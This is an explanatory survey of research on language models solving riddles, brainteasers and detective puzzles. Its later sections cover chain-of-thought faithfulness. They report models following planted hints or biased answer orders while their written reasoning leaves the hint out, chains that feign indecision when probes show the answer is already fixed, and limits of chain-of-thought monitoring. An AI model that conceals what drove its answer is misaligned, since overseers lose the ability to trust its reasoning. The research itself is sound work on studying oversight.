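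Evidence on the leading reasoning models of late 2026 is indirect. The gap between original and trivial puzzles was 27 points for o1 but 13 for o3, released a few months later. Reasoning models have improved a lot since, and the leading ones probably solve most of the trivial puzzles from 2025. Strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still commonly made the error in the first half of 2026, at least when they answered without long reasoning.

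## Riddles, brainteasers and detective stories: puzzles that turn on common sense

Unlike knights-and-knaves puzzles, which include everything the solver needs, commonsense puzzles leave something unsaid, and solvers often fill the gap wrongly. In one riddle, a man shaves every day but still has a long beard. The explanation is that he is a barber, but most people take "shaves" to mean "shaves himself".

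A chain of thought that starts from the usual reading of a riddle can be careful and still fail to solve it. In the riddle about a bearded man who shaves every day, a solver might reason that shaving removes a beard and a beard grows very little in a day, so the man's beard should be short unless his razor is blunt or he misses a patch. Each step is sensible. But once the solver reads "shaves" as "shaves other people", only one step is left, and a model could easily take it in a single forward pass. In contrast, everyone reads a coin-flip puzzle the same way, and the only difficulty is in working through the steps.

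If lucky guesses are ignored, the chance of a correct answer is a product:

p(correct) = p(right reading) × p(correct | right reading)

Models almost always interpret a long coin puzzle correctly, and written steps can then raise their chance of answering correctly from 50% to almost 100%. Suppose that a model interprets a riddle correctly 40% of the time and, when it does, answers correctly 95% of the time. It solves 38% of such riddles, and flawless steps after the interpretation would raise that only to 40%. To help more, the steps would have to improve the interpretation itself, for example by going through several meanings and dropping those that don't fit.

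### The same trick in a new setting

*BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) contains 373 puzzles of this type, collected from public websites. In 209 of them, the solver has to reinterpret a situation, as in the barber riddle. The other 164 depend on the letters of a word, as in the riddle about the cheese that is "made" backwards (Edam).

Each puzzle was turned into a multiple-choice question. For the situation puzzles, the premises were listed first, including the unstated ones. In one version of the cowboy riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays two days and leaves on Wednesday. The misleading premise is that Wednesday is a day of the week, and the correct answer replaces it with the premise that Wednesday is his horse. The wrong options change some other premise, for example by saying that he spent the two days in bed, and leave the contradiction in place. The last option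 is always "None of the above".

To test for memorised answers, Jiang and colleagues also wrote two variants of every puzzle. One rewords the puzzle, and the other moves its trick to a new setting. In one example of a new setting, a pilot takes off on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands on Tuesday; the answer is that the plane is called Tuesday. The table gives zero-shot results. The "all three" columns count a puzzle only if the solver got the original and both variants right.

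| Solver | Situation puzzles | All three | Word puzzles | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 24.4% | 1.4% | 25.3% | 1.8% |
| RoBERTa-L, a small 2019 model | 43.4% | 20.1% | 20.7% | 6.1% |
| The same model with extra commonsense training (CAR) | 10.9% | 2.4% | 29.9% | 6.1% |
| ChatGPT | 62.7% | 39.7% | 53.5% | 29.3% |
| People | 92.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 89.6% |

The commonsense training made RoBERTa-L do much worse than guessing on the situation puzzles. It had apparently learned to choose the ordinary associations that these puzzles exploit. ChatGPT was only partly consistent across the three versions of each situation puzzle. It solved all three versions of 39.7% of the puzzles, compared with about 24% if its successes on the versions had been independent.

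Memorisation explains some errors. Models correctly answered that a dog crossed a river without getting wet because the river was frozen. When the puzzle was changed so that a man who could not swim had to cross, they answered that he jumped half a mile. But ChatGPT generally did better on situation puzzles in a new setting (67.9%) than on the originals (60.8%), the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the new versions, which GPT-4 drafted, are more familiar or less misleading.

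The options also supply part of the solution, since one of them usually contains the right reading. In a small trial without options by Jiang and colleagues, people scored 2.64 on a five-point scale and language models scored 2.62. The large human lead in the table may therefore come more from recognising a good explanation than from thinking of one.

### What prompts add to riddles

Jiang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and another model between two and eight demonstrations, which had no clear effect on the situation puzzles and helped slightly on the word puzzles. This is probably because many word puzzles can be approached the same way, by looking at the letters. The trick in one situation puzzle, such as a horse being called Wednesday, doesn't help solve another about a barber.

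*SemEval-2024 Task 9* (Jiang, Ilievski and Ma, 2024) describes a competition held the following year, which produced similar evidence. Few-shot prompts made models more consistent across versions of the word puzzles but not of the situation puzzles, where the organisers think an example can mislead. The best teams scored 98.3% on situation puzzles and 99.0% on word puzzles, but they could train on about 80% of the collection, in which the same tricks recur, and the test had only around 100 puzzles of each type. In *BAMO at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, Ansari, Rostamkhani and Eetemadi (2024) tried fine-tuning two small models, asking six larger ones to reason step by step, and having three models discuss their answers until they agreed. Their best method reached 85% on the situation puzzles.

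As the comparison with trick-free copies showed, the leading models of 2026 solve most familiar riddles, although that success may rest partly on recall.

The strongest evidence that written steps can help with riddles comes from *Eliminating Reasoning via Inferring with Planning* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper presents MARB, a collection of 9,115 questions that includes riddles, brainteasers and jumbled sentences to put in order. It also presents an elimination prompt, which tells the model to list several answers, state what would have to be true for each, and discard those that conflict with the text or common sense.

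| Prompt | Riddles, PaLM 2 | Riddles, GPT-4 | Brainteasers, GPT-4 | Jumbled sentences, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 61.9% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 52.2% |
| Request to reason | 63.0% | 81.9% | 81.2% | 46.0% |
| Elimination | 62.8% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 67.9% |
| Elimination and request to reason | 63.4% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 51.9% |

On riddles, PaLM 2 scored about the same with every prompt, as the barber example suggests. GPT-4 gained 14 points when simply asked to reason. More elaborate prompts added nothing further on riddles and less than a point on brainteasers. Eight demonstrations with human-written explanations raised the riddle score a little more, to 85.6%, though a single demonstration lowered it slightly.

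Two explanations fit the scores. GPT-4 may have used its chain of thought to try several readings of a riddle, which a weaker model might not do. It may also have recalled more answers, since the riddles came from a public website and writing about a riddle gives a model more chances to recall the published answer.

A plain chain does harm on the jumbled sentences. In one example, PaLM 2 had to order three sentences about a man who watches television, goes for a walk in the park and meets a friend there. It put the walk first because that sentence sets the scene, so its order ended with the man back on his couch. As in the Game of 24, a chain that commits to a bad first step may not recover. The elimination prompt has the model compare complete orders, which suits this task better than it suits riddles.

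### Detective stories with and without the solution

In a detective story, the key facts are scattered among many irrelevant ones, so the solver has to notice a clue, see what it implies and connect it with others. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) uses 191 short mysteries from a website where readers choose the culprit, usually from four or five suspects. The stories average about 1,200 words. Readers had made an average of nearly 2,000 attempts per story, which makes the human scores unusually reliable.

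The researchers asked each model to answer immediately, to write a chain of thought before answering, or to answer after reading the story author's solution.

| Solver | Direct answer | Own chain of thought | Author's solution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 26% | 29% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 38% | 83% |
| Average reader | 47% | | |
| Ten best readers | 80–90% | | |

Neither model did much better than guessing, which would score 24%, when it answered without reasoning first. Reasoning hardly helped GPT-3.5, but it helped GPT-4 solve about 21 more stories. The author's solution helped far more than either model's own reasoning.

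That comparison shows that GPT-4 could usually follow a good explanation but seldom produced one. It shows less clearly which part of the explanation was missing, because an author's solution picks out the important details, draws the conclusions and nearly names the culprit. GPT-3.5 still got 37% of the answers wrong when given the solution, so even reading off the result was difficult for that model. Some of the stories may be poor puzzles, as Del and Fishel acknowledge, since even the best readers miss 10–20% of them.

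### Finding clues and combining them

DetectBench, a collection of 3,928 multiple-choice detective puzzles, allows a finer test because its creators marked the relevant clues in each text. *Piecing Together Clues* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes one puzzle in which someone kills a woman on a snowy night. A gas stove glows red-hot in her room and the window is shut. A neighbour testifies that he saw the killer through the window from 20 metres away, and describes a blond man with a beard and black-rimmed glasses.

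The neighbour's testimony is false because a window between a hot room and a snowy street fogs up, and nobody could see such details through it. The story never mentions fog, so a solver has to use everyday knowledge to infer it from the stove, the snow and the closed window, and then check the neighbour's statement against it.

*DetectBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a prompt for such puzzles. It has the model list every possible clue, connect the clues and draw new conclusions from them, look for answers that these conclusions suggest, and then rely on that reasoning more than on the original text. The table compares this prompt with others on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 version of GPT-4.

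| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 56.5% |
| Three demonstrations | 54.4% |
| Request to reason step by step | 60.7% |
| Several chains, keeping the longest | 61.9% |
| List and connect the clues | 61.5% |
| Plain question with the marked clues supplied | 64.8% |
| Plain question with the answer supplied | 99.0% |

Gu and colleagues' prompt had the highest accuracy for only three of the seven models they tested, though they call it superior to the others. For GPT-4, it was less than a point better than the ordinary request to reason. The clues GPT-4 named also matched the marked ones only slightly better than with the plain question (a text-overlap score of 45.5, compared with 44.4), so the gain in accuracy probably didn't come from finding more clues.

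The row with the clues supplied best shows where GPT-4 went wrong. University students got 74.1% right on a sample of the puzzles, almost 18 points more than GPT-4 with the plain question. Supplying the clues closed a little under half of that gap. At least as much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from working out what the evidence means as from finding it, which is the difficulty Gu and colleagues emphasise. In the fogged-window puzzle, for example, a model could list the snow and the stove and still not think of condensation.

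Finding the clues is a bigger problem in long texts. On 300 puzzles padded with unrelated Wikipedia articles to an average of 10,779 tokens, GPT-4 scored 36.3% with the plain question and 39.7% with the clue prompt. Even there, the prompt recovered only a small part of the loss.

Training helped more than prompting. After fine-tuning on 398 puzzles with their clues and reasoning, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights improved from 47.5% to 58.3%, slightly above GPT-4's score on the plain question. The model may have become better at using evidence, and it may also have learned conventions of the genre, such as that the most obvious suspect is rarely guilty.

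Newer tests use longer stories. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes one, WhodunIt, that consists of published mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie, with a median length of about 220 pages. A model has to name the culprit without the help of a list of suspects, but contamination is a serious risk with such famous books.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and the best of them probably now beat the average reader on the short mysteries, but the old difficulty remains. *AbductionBench* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, tried to solve a *True Detective* case about a murder in a department store. The prompt warned that the obvious reading of such puzzles is usually wrong. The model's intermediate reasoning was highly helpful by the benchmark's standards, but the model failed to rule out the last innocent suspect and accused the wrong person. A single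 case can't show how often current models reason usefully about the evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Where a chain of thought helps

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic comparison of how much a chain of thought helps in different subjects. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, which include coin flips and word sorting, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other subjects together, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

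Published results may favour methods that worked, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets. These are the zero-shot results, with direct answering first and a chain of thought second:

| Subject | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 → 50.2% | 36.5 → 63.3% |
| Symbolic tasks | 45.2 → 56.1% | 55.7 → 68.3% |
| Factual knowledge | 73.3 → 77.5% | 82.9 → 88.6% |
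| "Soft" reasoning about texts and stories | 58.3 → 60.3% | 65.9 → 74.0% |
| Common sense | 74.8 → 75.7% | 87.3 → 87.7% |

Worked examples did little to change which datasets benefited from chain-of-thought prompting. Even the gain on factual knowledge came largely from mathematical items. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

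To find out why, the researchers separated planning from execution. A model first translated a problem into a program or logical formulas. It then either answered at once, worked through the plan in writing, or handed the plan to a program that solved it. For many of the models and datasets, having a plan did not by itself account for most of the gain. Working through it in writing helped more, and handing it to a program usually worked best. Written steps therefore mainly help a model carry out operations and keep track of the results, and the barber riddle requires almost no operations.

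The averages exaggerate the division. The models already answered three quarters of the commonsense questions correctly without written steps, which left less room for improvement than in mathematics. Some of the remaining errors may be defensible answers that the key doesn't accept, such as "house" instead of "child's room" for the location of a toy car. The logic category also includes puzzles where the solver must find a rule from examples, and written reasoning has lowered accuracy on some of those.

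Stronger models also gained more on soft reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each improved by 8 points, while a small Qwen model lost 5. On one dataset of stories in which people move objects around, GPT-4o's score rose from 45.3% to 67.6%, presumably because the task resembles the puzzles about swapped balls, even though the text reads like ordinary fiction. Sprague and colleagues call such stories semi-symbolic. Their murder mysteries, for example, follow the rule that the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. Whether steps help depends on how a solution is built, which the subject of the text only roughly indicates.

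### Reasoning models and word groups

Sprague and colleagues tested no reasoning models. The division they found seems to have held at first for such models, since o3-mini made large gains on BIG-Bench Extra Hard but not on its tasks that involve judging causes or sarcasm.

Connections, a daily puzzle in *The New York Times*, lies between the two groups. The player sorts 16 words into four groups of four and has to work out the theme each group shares. The puzzle's author chooses words that fit more than one theme. "Sole", for example, could belong with other fish or with "heel", "tongue" and "lace" as parts of a shoe. There are 2,627,625 ways to form the groups, far too many to write out.

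Ordinary models did badly at the New York Times game Connections. *Connecting the Dots* (Prisha Samadarshi and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, fully solved 18% of 438 puzzles. OpenAI's o1 later scored about 90% on a public leaderboard run by Lech Mazur, who then added decoy words to make the puzzles harder. The leading models of late 2026 very likely solve nearly all of the puzzles without added decoys.

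Each theme in Connections depends on reading words in the right sense, and writing out steps did little to help older models with that kind of difficulty. But the puzzle also makes mistakes visible. If a model puts "sole" with the fish, it may find five fish and only three parts of a shoe, and a long chain of thought lets it go back and regroup the words. A model that misjudges whether a remark is sarcastic has no such clue, because the wrong judgement contradicts nothing in the text. Whether long reasoning helps a reasoning model therefore probably depends on whether a wrong reading leads to a conflict that the model can notice, as it would in many riddles and detective stories.

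### Insight or enumeration

With a long chain, a model can also solve a brainteaser without seeing the trick. Suppose the question is how many matches it takes to find the winner of a knockout tournament with 100 players. The model can add up the matches in each round, giving a bye whenever the number of players is odd: 50 + 25 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 99. The trick is to notice that every match eliminates one player, so eliminating 99 players takes 99 matches.

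*Creativity or Brute Force?*, a 2025 study by Simeng Han and colleagues, examined this difference with brainteasers told as long stories. The researchers evaluated the quality and creativity of the solutions as well as the answers. They also had models translate the stories into precise mathematical problems, correct their own work using a reference solution, sketch solutions step by step and use hints. Models often found the creative solution, but sometimes used brute force when a more efficient route existed.

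Solving a brainteaser does not necessarily show that a model has insight. A person working by hand has good reason to look for a shortcut, but a model that can write thousands of tokens may succeed without one. If the puzzle asks how many matches a knockout tournament needs, adding players would not reveal which method the model used, since doubling the number of players adds only one round to the count. A better test would make counting round by round impractical while keeping the shortcut just as short, for example by asking for a proof that the number of matches is always one less than the number of players.

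## Puzzles with a planted hint: whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model working on a knockout-tournament puzzle may write that every match eliminates one player, but its answer alone doesn't show whether it used this shortcut. To test whether the written steps produce the answer, researchers have planted hints in prompts and altered chains of thought, then checked what changed.

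Whether a chain mentions what influenced the answer is separate from whether it is valid and whether the answer depends on it. Suppose Ana and Carla flip a coin that starts heads up, Ben leaves it alone, and the prompt adds that a professor thinks the coin is now tails up. The model writes that all three flipped the coin, so it is tails up, and does not mention the professor. The chain is invalid and omits the hint, but the answer may still depend on the chain.

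*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that when models write out a search before solving a maze, some invalid chains end in correct answers and some valid chains end in wrong ones. Readers can tell from the text alone whether a chain is valid, but the other two questions require experiments on the model.

### Demonstrations whose answer is always "A"

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, with the options in the prompt's worked examples reordered so that the right answer was always "A". This made the models more likely to choose "A" on new questions, and they wrote reasoning that supported that choice without mentioning the pattern.

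In an invented example, Jerry lies, Vina says that Jerry tells the truth, and the question is whether Vina tells the truth. Option A is "yes" and option B, the right answer, is "no". A model biased toward A might write that Vina is standing up for Jerry, as an honest person would, and choose A. A reader would take this for an ordinary mistake in logic and have no reason to suspect that the order of the options caused it.

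The commentary *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* presents the result as evidence against a simple picture in which the question leads to the chain, which leads to the answer. But the pattern may have acted through the chain, by making the model more likely to write steps that favour "A". Testing this requires changing the chain itself.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a chain

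Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a chat model of 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain off after every sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If m(f) is the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only a fraction f of its chain, then the score is roughly:

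dependence = 1 − average of m(f) over the cut points

A score of 0 means the model would have given the same answer before writing anything. In another test, a language model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. The table gives both scores for six of the eight sets.

| Questions | Dependence, chain cut off | Dependence, mistake added | Accuracy without → with a chain |
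|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96% |

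The full chain changed the model's immediate answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the school science questions. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2% of the population. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model correctly calculated 6% from the wrong figure. 6% was not an option, so the model chose 4.67%, although the right answer was slightly closer to 6%.

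A changed answer like this one is good evidence that the model used its chain of thought. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the mistake or corrected it.

Rewording the chains hardly affected accuracy, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the wording. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and they also failed to in the 2022 experiments.

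Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. When the models added up lists of 2 to 16 numbers, the larger ones again depended less on their written steps, and all models depended less on them when the sums were easier.

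They describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning. The title of a later paper, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggests another reading. A model that can already do a sum in one pass will give the same answer with or without written steps, so a low faithfulness score may only mean that the puzzle was easy for that model. Its steps could still correctly describe how the sum works.

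### Reasoning models that repair their chains

The ambiguity of an unchanged answer matters more for reasoning models, which often correct themselves. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on problems that all nine had solved, including 326 from BIG-Bench Hard. They interrupted each model's own chain at one of five points, altered it in one of seven ways, and let the model continue from there eight times. Some alterations were harmless, while others added a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

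Most models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. They often wrote "Wait" just after the altered passage and then corrected it. A wrong step also made the chain 9–32% longer in eight of the nine models, which suggests they were correcting the error rather than ignoring it. So when a reasoning model reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its chain, the chain may still have contributed to that answer.

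Expressing doubt seems to help a model recover from changes to its chain of reasoning. When the researchers replaced part of a chain with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic, adding the word "Wait" improved recovery. On the BIG-Bench Hard problems, the gain was 20.5 percentage points when the unrelated text came a tenth of the way through the chain. For the other alterations at that point, the gain was about 3 points or less.

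Rewording did more harm than it had in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Although it kept the meaning, it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more consistently than any other alteration. The reworded chains contained about half as many expressions of doubt as usual, and the models then continued in the same confident style. In most models, the chain also became much shorter. The chains reworded in 2023 averaged only four sentences and probably contained little self-checking that rewording could remove.

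Von Recum and colleagues also switched models partway through a chain, just after an alteration at the 30% mark. On 97% of problems, QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, usually reached the right answer when it took over from a model with 1.5 billion weights. The small model's figure was 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B, compared with 65% when it continued its own chains. At that early point, the ability of the model that continues matters far more than the text it continues from.

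### One model's chain for another model's zebra puzzle

Later parts of a chain help another model more than earlier parts do. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, had three models write chains for zebra puzzles from ZebraLogic and gave the chains to four weaker models. On their own, the weaker models solved 8–62% of the puzzles, while the three models that wrote the chains solved 80–96%. With a complete chain, a weaker model's accuracy differed from that of the model that wrote it by 3.6 points on average.

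A complete chain usually contains the solution, so the weaker model may have copied it. To separate copying from reasoning, Cheng and colleagues divided each chain into ten parts and revealed them one after another. After each part, the receiving model either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first.

When the model had to answer at once, it first solved a zebra puzzle after an average of 83% of the solution's entries had appeared in the text, compared with 38% when it could continue reasoning. So another model can reason from a partly filled grid. The 38% may somewhat underestimate how much help a model needs, because the weaker models could have solved some of the puzzles without help.

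The difference was larger on AIME, the mathematics competition. When the receiving model had to answer at once, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. In a sample of these early successes, the useful text was a general approach, such as a good equation to set up, about as often as it was a concrete intermediate result.

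These experiments show that the written steps contain usable information, but not that the model that wrote them used that information to reach its own answer. The model could have written useful steps without relying on them, just as a teacher who knows the answer by heart can write a solution that helps a student.

### Hints that reasoning models leave out

In 2025, Anthropic again studied what a chain of thought mentions, this time with the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or invented metadata that contains an answer. When the models used the hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For hints such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

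The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models did not omit it just to be brief. Training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The rates differ widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with the same types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgment was least common, at 35.5%, for hints that came from a model's own earlier answer.

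Such figures depend partly on who grades the chains and which text they read. In earlier work on these same cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the chains gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the final replies, so someone who reads only the replies will miss most acknowledgements. A keyword match does not prove that the model relied on the hint.

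Most of these questions test knowledge, but Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. One plausible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the clues, which gives the model a reason to discuss it, while a helpful hint points to the same answer as the clues. If so, some of the failures to mention helpful hints may be harmless, because the model could have reached the answer without them.

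### Whether an unmentioned hint makes the steps idle

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers infer too much from omitted hints. A chain compresses a very large calculation into a few sentences, so it will leave things out, but that does not make it false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models on multi-step science and general-knowledge questions. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention it.

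They then tested whether those silent chains affected the answer. The method, called mediation analysis, uses two chains for each question, an old one written without the hint and a new one written with it. The experimenter can combine either chain with either prompt. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

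The second line removes the hint from the prompt but keeps the chain that the model wrote when the hint was there. If the hinted answer is still more likely than before, the hint must have influenced the answer through the written steps.

For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. When metadata revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, as one would expect if the model took the answer from the metadata and then justified it. When black squares marked the correct options in the demonstrations, more of the effect passed through the chain of thought.

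This is good evidence that a chain can omit a hint and still help produce the answer. But such a chain is not necessarily a good explanation. For example, a professor's opinion may lead a model to write a biased argument, which then leads it to the professor's answer. The argument helped produce the answer, but a reader still doesn't learn why the model wrote that argument instead of another.

In another test, Zaman and Srivastava use a method from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). They train a model to forget the content of one step and then ask the question again without a chain. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on that content internally. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the silent chains they could test this way contained such a step. Because the model answers without a chain, the test shows that a step matches what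 the model relies on, but not that writing the step down affected the answer.

Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated 128 chains per question and estimated how often at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. For the professor's hint, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its chains would also mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time. Readers normally see one chain, so the single-attempt rate is the rate that matters in practice.

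### Reading the answer inside the model

Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's internal activations while it is still writing its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from those activations. They compared the probes with a second language model that read the chain of thought so far and judged whether the chain had settled on an answer.

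On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the beginning of the chain, long before the text indicated it. The model wrote as if undecided when its answer was largely fixed. On GPQA Diamond's hard science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the chain grew, at roughly the same pace as the text revealed the answer.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the two predictions improved. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the averages were 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text did not closely track its internal state even on the hard questions.

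Sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared almost only in chains where the probes also showed a large shift, which suggests that "wait" usually reflects real uncertainty. Stopping a chain as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Many later steps on easy questions are therefore unnecessary for the answer, though some may be checks that rarely find an error.

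*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) divides solutions to mathematics and science problems into eight kinds of step, such as recalling a formula, deducing a consequence or doing arithmetic. A probe on the internal state of Qwen3-8B distinguished them with a score of 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that saw only the words scored 0.85, so the internal state contained more than the vocabulary of the step. Blocking the model's access to earlier reasoning weakened the signal at the start of a step, which shows that the signal depends on what came before.

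When a model writes a deduction, its internal state is different from when it recalls a formula. That makes it harder to dismiss the steps as surface imitation. But the probe identifies the kind of step, not its content, and a model can be in a "deduction" state while deducing something false.

### Puzzles too hard to answer directly

If a model cannot solve a puzzle in one forward pass, the answer cannot be fixed before the model starts writing. If it solves the puzzle by writing out intermediate results, those results must be part of the computation. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation research group METR, similarly describes the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning more than a story about the model's reasoning.

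A planted hint can test whether the written reasoning produces the answer if the model has to work out what the hint means. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) gave 11 models hard science questions that they could usually answer correctly, along with hints pointing to a wrong option. Simple hints named the option. Complex hints encoded it, for example as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. Here X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

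With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted option more often than it did with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the decoding. This fits the idea that they needed the chain of thought to decode it. However, they may have ignored complex hints because decoding them was not worth the effort, so the low rate of silent use is weaker evidence for this idea than the written decoding.

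Dhoot therefore also measured which hints each model could decode without writing out its reasoning. Nearly every model decoded every type of hint with a chain of thought, but results varied widely without one. Most models could solve small elimination puzzles, such as finding the option that is not A and is in an odd position, without written steps, but GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo 3 32B mostly could not. Most models needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

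Whether a model has to write out its steps depends on the model as well as the puzzle, and a newer model may be able to skip steps that an older one had to write. But in every combination of model and hint, including those where the model could decode the hint without writing, it mentioned the hint in more than 70% of the cases where it followed it.
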